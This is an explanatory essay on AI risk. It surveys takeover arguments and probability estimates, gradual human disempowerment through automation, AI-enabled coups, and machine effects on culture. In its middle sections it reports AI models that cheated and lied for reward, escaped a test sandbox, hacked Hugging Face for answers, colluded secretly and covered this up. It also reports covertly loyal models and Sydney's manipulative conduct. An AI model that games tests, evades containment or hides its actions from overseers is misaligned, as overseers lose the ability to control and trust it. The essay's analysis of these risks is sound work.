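The proposal could still work after people had lost every other means of control. But evolution gave human parents their response to a crying baby, and nobody yet knows how to train an equivalent into a machine or check that it is there. Parental care also protects a child's welfare much better than the child's influence over decisions. Parents decide where a child lives and when it goes to bed, often despite the child's objections. They hand over control as the child grows up, but humanity would not grow up in that sense, so people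 under a motherly AI might live very well while having very little say in decisions.

### Do AI systems have conflicting goals?

Many sceptics accept that AI is powerful but deny that it has goals of its own. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses as science fiction the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals. It also denies that anyone can measure machine and human intelligence on one scale, or that machines can improve themselves without limit. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) compared AI to fire, a power that people have to tame, and rejected the idea that AI is a rival intelligence.

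Russell's version of the argument does not depend on AI forming its own goals, so sceptics who show that AI has no will of its own have not answered it. In his account, people give a very competent machine a fixed objective, describe it badly and then can't stop the machine from pursuing it. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and people use the third to undo the first two. The machine might also act in advance to stop anyone interfering with its objective.

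Developers train today's chatbots by rewarding good results rather than by writing in a single objective, so these models differ somewhat from the machines Russell had in mind. In his published Hinton Lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

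His main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a closed environment. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) recounts that the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that the agents communicated secretly on message boards and covered up their cheating.

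People interpret this incident differently. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over fully. The Breakthrough Journal essay, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. These descriptions are compatible, because the agents pursued a goal that came from their training but did so against the wishes of the people in charge. Jones's comparison also fails here, because a fire does not plan a way around a firebreak. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, which is far more limited than running the world.

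Ngo saw the same weak point six years earlier. Of the four steps in his argument, he was most confident that people would build machines much more intelligent than themselves and least confident that these machines would pursue long-term, large-scale goals. He worried that he was thinking of them too much like people. He wrote that humans got where they are through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence, and that a machine might not have that drive.

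Rafizadeh goes further, suggesting that a superintelligence might turn out to be kind. He argues that humans assume any intelligent being would want to dominate because they evolved under scarcity and competition. He adds that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the most peaceful. He is right that nobody should assume that a machine has human motives. But he says he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense, and his sense leans towards empathy, which makes his claim partly true by definition. Introducing Christiano in Toronto, Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". The Hugging Face incident supports Hinton, since the models' skill at hacking did not make them respect the rules.

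### How likely is an AI takeover?

Christiano gave the most discussed recent answer on 9 November 2026, in the first of his three Hinton Lectures. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

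He said the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, since he doesn't expect them to go that fast. Two months earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. For that to be true, the chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least about one in five, since cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada.

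Christiano admits that he has no model behind these numbers and calls any such figure a subjective opinion, but his reasons are easier to assess. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems now do about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also pointed to the surge of AI results in mathematics in October, which he thinks exceeded the progress of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research itself sped up as much. These results, together with incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, are good evidence that capability is growing quickly and that control is imperfect. They are weaker evidence that AI systems could defeat governments, which none has tried to do.

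Hinton had been saying that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. After hearing Christiano say that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", he called the prospect terrifying and said he would pass the warning on to government leaders. In December 2024 he had put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 30 years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). His new alarm adds little independent evidence for the shorter timescale, which he took from Christiano. But others inside the industry give similar figures for the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports.

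Smith draws a gloomy conclusion from an analogy with pets. After his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, he reflected that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, and he thinks they should apply the same caution to intelligence. He writes that from now on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger". The comparison shows that a powerful companion can be dangerous without meaning any harm. But people control tigers with fences and tranquilliser darts, even though no unarmed person could win a fight with one. Smith would reply that people do this through intelligence, the advantage they are losing. That reply relies on the first premise of the gorilla argument, which Henrich disputes.

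Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed a 10% estimate from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. These are fair criticisms of the numbers, and Christiano would agree with much of them, but unreliable estimates are not evidence that the risk is small.

Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, that treating AI as a normal technology is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he expects laws, organisations and habits to keep changing slowly whatever happens in AI research. Christiano now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up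 from one half two months earlier, though he has low confidence in the data behind this estimate.

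## Can people lose influence without any machine seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if no machine tried to take it. Managers and officials would replace people with AI one job at a time, usually for a sensible reason. Eventually companies and governments could manage without most people and would have little reason to serve them.

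### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing.
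3. If machines supply the labour and thought, the second support disappears and the first gets weaker.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A rich industry can buy political favours, for example.
6. If several of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and in the end unable even to feed themselves.

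The second claim matters most, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour. It is also easy to overstate, because the need for workers has never protected every group. Rulers have starved and murdered their own subjects by the million, as Stalin did in Ukraine in 1932 and 1933. But no ruler could dispense with nearly the whole population, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit. They apply the same reasoning to culture, where machines may come to make and choose much of what people read and watch.

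### Wages and purchases

Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and most of that money starts out as pay. If machines do the work, the money stops going mainly to workers, who then have less to spend, and companies cater more to whoever has the money instead. Strikes also lose their power, since they do little harm to an employer who has a machine that can do the job.

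Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both, so a worker who loses one job to it may find it can do the next one too.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to adopt AI even if nobody wants the overall result. A firm whose staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a model takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Expectations alone can speed up adoption. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has little reason to spend four years learning it, which leaves fewer human translators to compete with AI.

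*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how AI could push wages below what it costs to keep a person alive. If developers can multiply AI workers faster than anyone can build factories, there will be too little equipment for all the workers, and wages could fall that far. Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing out that someone who is worse than a rival at everything can still earn money, because the rival can't do everything at once and does best to concentrate on its strengths. But those earnings may not be enough to live on. Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them, even though they could pull as much as ever.

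Wages may give no early warning that people are losing influence. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes a simplified model, drawing on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Better machines make workers more productive while many tasks still need people, but once few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them.

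### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of that in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 and wages to 80. Workers earn a third more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 8%. Suppose also that companies running AI systems bid for the same land and energy that people need, and the cost of necessities rises from 30 to 90. Workers can then no longer afford necessities on their wages, even though the economy produces ten times as much as before.

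| | Before AI | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 8% | 8% |
| Cost of necessities | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Left over | 30 | 50 | −10 |

The workers in this example own nothing and get nothing from the government. If they received just over 1% of the other 920, they could afford necessities again. To get back to 60% of all income, they would need 520, which is more than half of that 920. So in a very rich economy, keeping people influential takes a much larger transfer of income than keeping them alive.

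### Taxes and officials

Governments have depended on their citizens for money, administration and force. As long as most tax revenue comes from people's work, even a selfish government gains from educating them and keeping them productive. A government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies would gain much less from doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources rather than from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and get free schooling and health care, but they can't vote out their king. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment.

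Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI revenue arrives. But Norway's government still needed its citizens, because oil never replaced them as teachers, police officers or engineers.

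Officials also limit what a government can do. A tax inspector can overlook an honest mistake, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with AI systems that did only what the government told them would remove this discretion. A government might want such systems for that reason, as well as to lower costs and because it fears rival countries will automate first. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could draft laws so long and complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

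### Soldiers and votes

Even though machines are stronger than people, people's strength has long given them political leverage because rulers needed them to fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with the people who supplied their taxes and soldiers. Swedish campaigners for the vote summed this up in the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918, near the end of a war in which millions of men had served, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19.

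In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that societies become more equal as a larger share of the population serves in the army. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain why rulers might even give up power. Conscripts fight badly if they gain nothing from winning, so the elite promises them a share of the country's wealth. But the elite could break that promise once the war is over. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it.

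The pattern has large exceptions. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 but gave the rich far more weight in elections to the Prussian parliament until 1918. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though they did not serve in any army. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide study, Adam Przeworski concluded that the poor usually won the vote because elites feared unrest. But that explanation still depends on the numbers and strength of the poor, and a government with an automated police force would have much less to fear from a crowd.

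Technology has reduced the need for soldiers before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014), covers 13 great powers over four centuries. Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and nobody lost the vote as a result, so political rights can outlast the military need that helped to create them. But the government still relied on Americans for taxes and labour. If AI met those needs too, citizens would have to keep their rights when the government no longer had any of its old reasons for granting them.

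### Coups without soldiers

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers climbed the fences and voted within three hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

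In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that this protection disappears once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Developers could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a few people at an AI company or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and persuasion.

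In all three cases people seize power and the machines obey them. A coup is sudden and deliberate, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow change that nobody plans. Both become possible because the people at the top no longer need many others to cooperate. Robots still can't do most of what soldiers do, so armies will probably need people for longer than offices will.

### How pressure spreads

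If the economy stopped serving people, the state could step in. In the worked example, the government could tax 100 of the 920 that does not go to workers and give it to them, so they could afford necessities even at the higher price.

But citizens would also get more than half their income from the government, which would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The policy solves the economic problem by making everything depend on the state, just when the state has less reason to listen. The government could put pressure on citizens by withholding their payments, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding labour or taxes.

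The companies would still have 820 and could spend some of it on politics. Tobacco firms used their profits for decades to influence legislation and public opinion. AI companies have an even stronger argument to offer politicians, because a country that slows down automation may fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. A government that wants to keep up with a rival's army also has a reason to help its own AI companies grow. People could lose influence this way without anyone intending it.

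But economies, states and cultures can correct one another. Davidson, who also wrote a response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why systems that start out serving people would not help keep one another serving them. Governments have broken up monopolies, and voters have thrown out governments that let prices rise. Kulveit and colleagues show that harmful influence can spread between these systems, but not that it usually will.

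### Has it begun?

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is the most obvious figure to watch. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it had stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, but US Commerce Department figures show a fall. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, pay and benefits peaked at about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 and fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures the share differently, put it at 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

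AI is unlikely to explain most of this fall, which began half a century before chatbots. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very profitable companies with few staff. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) compared the recent drop with earlier ones and found that the share moved with the business cycle in much the same way, and that shifts of activity within the economy contributed about as much as before. According to the economist Gregory Daco, quoted in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the surprising recent gains in productivity predate AI.

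Part of the fall in the labour share comes from how income is recorded. Many doctors, lawyers and fund managers own the firms they work for and take their earnings as profit rather than wages, partly for tax reasons. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by econjared, cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this kind of reclassification accounts for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000.

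AI can lower workers' share of income without replacing any of them. In Taiwan, pay fell from 43.03% of economic output in 2024 to a record low of 41.27% in 2025, according to UDN's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高* (2026). An official at the national statistics agency linked the fall to the AI boom, which has enriched chipmakers that spend far more on equipment than on staff. He added that some of the profits reach households as dividends. The same thing happens in America on a larger scale. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

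Jobs data come closer to measuring replacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the labour-market research organisations Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The study found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

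That difference between industries is the best sign that AI plays a part, and it fits the prediction that companies will stop training people for work they expect to automate. But higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain much of the gap, as the researchers acknowledge. The decline in their figures starts in April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old and could do little office work unaided. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also notes that these industries were cutting jobs long before AI threatened wider losses.

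The change could start slowly and then speed up. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment may at first rise gradually, as firms that employ both people and machines reduce their share of people. It can then jump in an industry that has split into firms staffed entirely by people and firms run entirely by machines. As soon as the machine-run firms become cheaper, they can drive the others out of business.

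*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes gradual accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The criticism is fair in principle, because a long pause at today's level would leave people with plenty of work that machines do badly. But there is no sign of a pause in the recent data.

Voters still influence governments. Hindustan Times reports that anger over the cost of living helped the Democrats win big in the November midterm elections. An investment strategist at the bank UBS expects politicians to resist if the labour share keeps falling sharply. So the first of the two supports that Kulveit and colleagues describe still works, even if the second has begun to weaken.

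### Would owners and voters stay in control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson makes the main objection to the argument that people could lose influence without any machine seizing it. He argues that if machines do all the work, people will earn no wages, but the income will go to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, developers could copy them so easily that competition would push their pay down to running costs, or the government could tax that pay at more than 50%. People who know nothing about investing could have AI invest for them.

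Davidson argues that presidents and chief executives will keep their formal powers and, if AI does what they ask, will have honest and extremely able advisers to warn them of trouble. Because only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, they should be able to agree not to compete in ways that would leave them all without power. He accepts that most people could lose a great deal of influence to this elite. But he guesses that everyone, including the elite, losing influence despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

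In *Also very rough response*, a comment on Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit argued that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so living off shares makes people more dependent on the state. A colleague who answered for him added that people who lose their savings can live on their wages if they can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Pensioners are a good test of the argument because they do little paid work, yet politicians still court them. But they vote in countries whose governments depend on millions of workers, including the pensioners' own children.

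Kulveit also doubts that formal power will remain real power. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks government AI would probably serve the institution rather than the person at its head, and that the people nominally in charge would end up approving whatever it proposed.

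Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender, but violence explains only part of it. No monarch has vetoed a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, although nobody has abolished the veto. Britain's monarchs also remained rich, which supports Kulveit's claim that people can keep their wealth and titles and still lose control of decisions.

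A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave another reason the elite might fail to protect itself. Leaders may accept a bargain in which AI makes them rich and powerful for a century and then does as it pleases. Once some accept, the others have to do the same or fall behind.

Davidson's original essay also gives the best case he could make for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that never seek power but serve their users badly. To keep up, people would have to use AI that gave them less than 1% of the value it produced and put the rest into its own aims. The systems would flatter their users, most people would prefer not to hear the truth, and governments would tell themselves that competition left them no choice. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

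The objection is strong against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its influence while AI remained obedient, but weaker against the claim that most individuals would lose theirs. According to Federal Reserve figures, the poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the shares that households hold. If wages disappeared, these people would live on what others decided to give them, and it would make little difference to them whether those others were a hundred billionaires or a network of machines. The objection also assumes that AI systems will do what people ask, but the models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test did not.

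### What could keep people in control?

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They first propose measuring it by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws become. These figures might give some warning while people could still respond. But measuring disempowerment would be hard. Economists still can't agree on what the labour share means, even with decades of data.

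*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests describing human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful say. It concedes that this score would not show how influence is distributed among people, so a country under one all-powerful human dictator might score well. The paper also points out that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover it, which a low score at one moment does not show.

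Redistribution is the most familiar remedy. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use soon, while they still need their citizens' support and have a reason to look after them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes registering AI agents as companies with human owners, argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, so the remedies will mostly have to be political. Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone a lump sum that they must invest, with only the interest available to spend. This would give people an income that doesn't depend on a new political decision every year.

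Alaska has paid its residents such an income, a yearly dividend from its oil fund, since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. It made him unpopular, and he dropped out of his re-election campaign two years later. So a government can take the money back, but people can punish it for doing so as long as they can vote. As the worked example shows, redistribution can prevent absolute disempowerment quite cheaply. It would have to be far larger to preserve people's share of influence, and those who would have to pay for it would have the means to resist.

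Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that people can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for workers. These jobs would preserve more influence than a cash payment, because carers and teachers can strike. But if AI could do these jobs too, the workers would be there only because the government chose to employ them, and a strike would put much less pressure on the government.

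Other proposals would use rules to keep humans in control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

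Such a code deals with machines that disobey, but in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence even though the machines obey. A tax office that has replaced its inspectors with AI can keep an off switch, but using it would stop tax collection. A rule that humans must stay in control also doesn't specify which humans. A model that always obeyed the authorised person would be very useful to a president planning a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties.

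Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI may own. They regard these measures mainly as stopgaps, because any measure that costs money gives companies a reason to evade it and other countries a chance to get ahead. They also propose AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. Davidson likes this idea too, and it may be the most promising point of agreement between them. The delegates would work only if people could trust them and institutions still had to listen to them.

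Competition between countries is the reason for seeking international rules. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agreement on oversight could stop countries from gaining an advantage by dropping oversight. But none of the four topics would limit how many workers, officials or soldiers a country may replace with AI.

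## What becomes of culture when machines make and pass on much of it?

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep culture aligned with their interests in the same two ways they keep governments aligned. They steer it on purpose, as when parents and teachers choose what children learn. Culture also depends on people to continue it, so a song or custom survives only if it suits them well enough for them to keep it going. Machines that write, teach and recommend could weaken both kinds of influence.

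### How culture evolves

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that people get from one another and that can affect how they behave, such as recipes, religions, slang and ways of building a boat. Culture changes over time somewhat as species do. It varies, as when cooks in the same village make slightly different bread. People pass it on by teaching and copying, and they select among the variants, for instance by copying the neighbour whose bread rises best. Nobody has to understand why a recipe works, so a safe way of preparing nardoo could have developed without anyone knowing about vitamins.

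This process favours whatever spreads, which may not be good for anyone. Smoking spread around the world because nicotine is addictive. But until now every idea and practice has needed people to carry it, and one that ruins those people eventually runs out of them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex even within marriage, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

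The limit has always been loose. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the British. The famine that followed discredited the prophecy, but only after about 40,000 people had starved.

### Carriers that can't starve

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove even this limit, because it is the first technology that could replace people in every part of cultural evolution. The printing press copied books, but people still had to write and read them. Libraries already preserve the ideas of dead religions, but AI systems could also look for converts and answer their doubts. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, it could do far more harm to people than earlier ones, since it would no longer depend on living followers.

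If AI systems spread much of our culture, ideas that they easily understand and pass on would have an advantage, as would ideas that benefit them. People who make videos already adapt their work to the recommendation software that determines who sees it, and they might adapt it more if much of their audience were machines.

Speed would be a danger even if people still did all the selecting. AI systems can produce and test thousands of versions of a message, so they could find more addictive entertainment or more convincing conspiracy theories much faster than people do. Societies usually need years to learn to resist something new, as they did with spam. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural antibodies and worry that people won't have time to develop them.

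Their example of a cultural strain that suits machines is Sydney. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users found that it sometimes called itself Sydney, the company's internal code name. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Users posted their conversations and newspapers reported on them, so Sydney ended up in the text that developers use to train new models. Llama 3.1 405B, which a different company, Meta, released the following year, slips into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

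Sydney shows that a personality can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone planning it. But mostly people spread it, because they found Sydney funny or alarming. People also limit its spread, since AI companies now usually modify their models to keep it from emerging. A model that can imitate Sydney when prompted, as it can Sherlock Holmes, may have no tendency to do so otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm so far is small.

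### Machine culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, give a more neutral account in *Machine culture* (2023). They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and expect machines to affect cultural variation, transmission and selection for better and for worse.

Machines add variation to culture by combining ideas from fields or languages that no one person knows all of, and by finding solutions people would never have reached. Some of these become part of human culture. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, describes an experiment in which people learned strategies discovered by a machine and then taught them to others. Such strategies last only under certain conditions, including that people can see they work better.

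Chatbots can help pass on culture by acting as patient teachers, and developers have used language models to help revive dying languages. But the models work poorly in languages with little written text, so if a speaker of such a language relies on a chatbot to edit her writing, it may lose some of what made it distinctive.

Selection by machines began with search engines and social media. Much of this software is designed to hold users' attention, which tends to favour posts that express moral outrage. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that engineers could instead program it to favour posts that help opposing groups understand each other. People also select machines, by rating chatbots' answers during training and by no longer using products they dislike.

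Kulveit and colleagues say little about this last kind of selection, which gives people a way to correct machine culture. But Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this selection could spread highly believable myths, because people reward answers they find convincing. They describe all the effects they list as tentative, but researchers have since measured some of them.

### Do people pick up machines' habits?

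Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so researchers could use those words to trace its influence. "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but a chatbot may have written those sentences. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. It compares the use of each word with that of a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The effect was weaker elsewhere, with "delve" up only 9% in a sample covering all topics.

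Yakura and colleagues had 496 people each play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People pick up words from each other in the same way, so the result shows that they treat a chatbot much like any other conversation partner, at least for a few minutes.

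Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 35% below the expected level in the sample covering all topics. By then many people recognised the word as a sign of machine-written text, though OpenAI had also released a newer model to free users. If recognition caused the fall, people learned to resist this influence within about two years. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots and so fewer try to avoid them.

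### Does AI make work more alike?

AI may also make people's ideas more alike, which matters more than a shared vocabulary. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with. But those stories were also about 10% more similar to one another.

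*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when stories pass from one author to the next. The researchers arranged authors in grids of 25, some with only people, some with only GPT-4o and some with half of each. All began with the same story, about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, every author chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. The 879 people who took part did not know that AI might have written some of the stories. Another 100 people rated the stories.

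The raters gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.6 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for the human-only stories and 2.3 for the mixed ones. The AI-only stories were also the most varied at first, but they became more alike as the model kept writing about dreams and the cosmos. People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories. The mixed groups' stories started with little variety but gained the most and ended up the most varied.

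Both results can be right. Doshi and Hauser's writers all got ideas separately from the same model, whereas Shiiku and colleagues' mixed groups kept combining the model's inventions with people's tendency to stick to the original story. The second experiment used one model and one opening story and measured variety by how much the stories' words overlapped, so it reveals little about variety in plot or meaning. Still, it suggests that culture would lose variety if machines mostly copied other machines.

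That could happen as AI output becomes training data for new models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that culture could become detached from human experience this way without people noticing. Developers have a strong reason to prevent the worst cases, since customers don't want a model that writes about the cosmos no matter what they ask for, but they have less reason to preserve differences that few customers would miss.

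### Can chatbots change people's minds?

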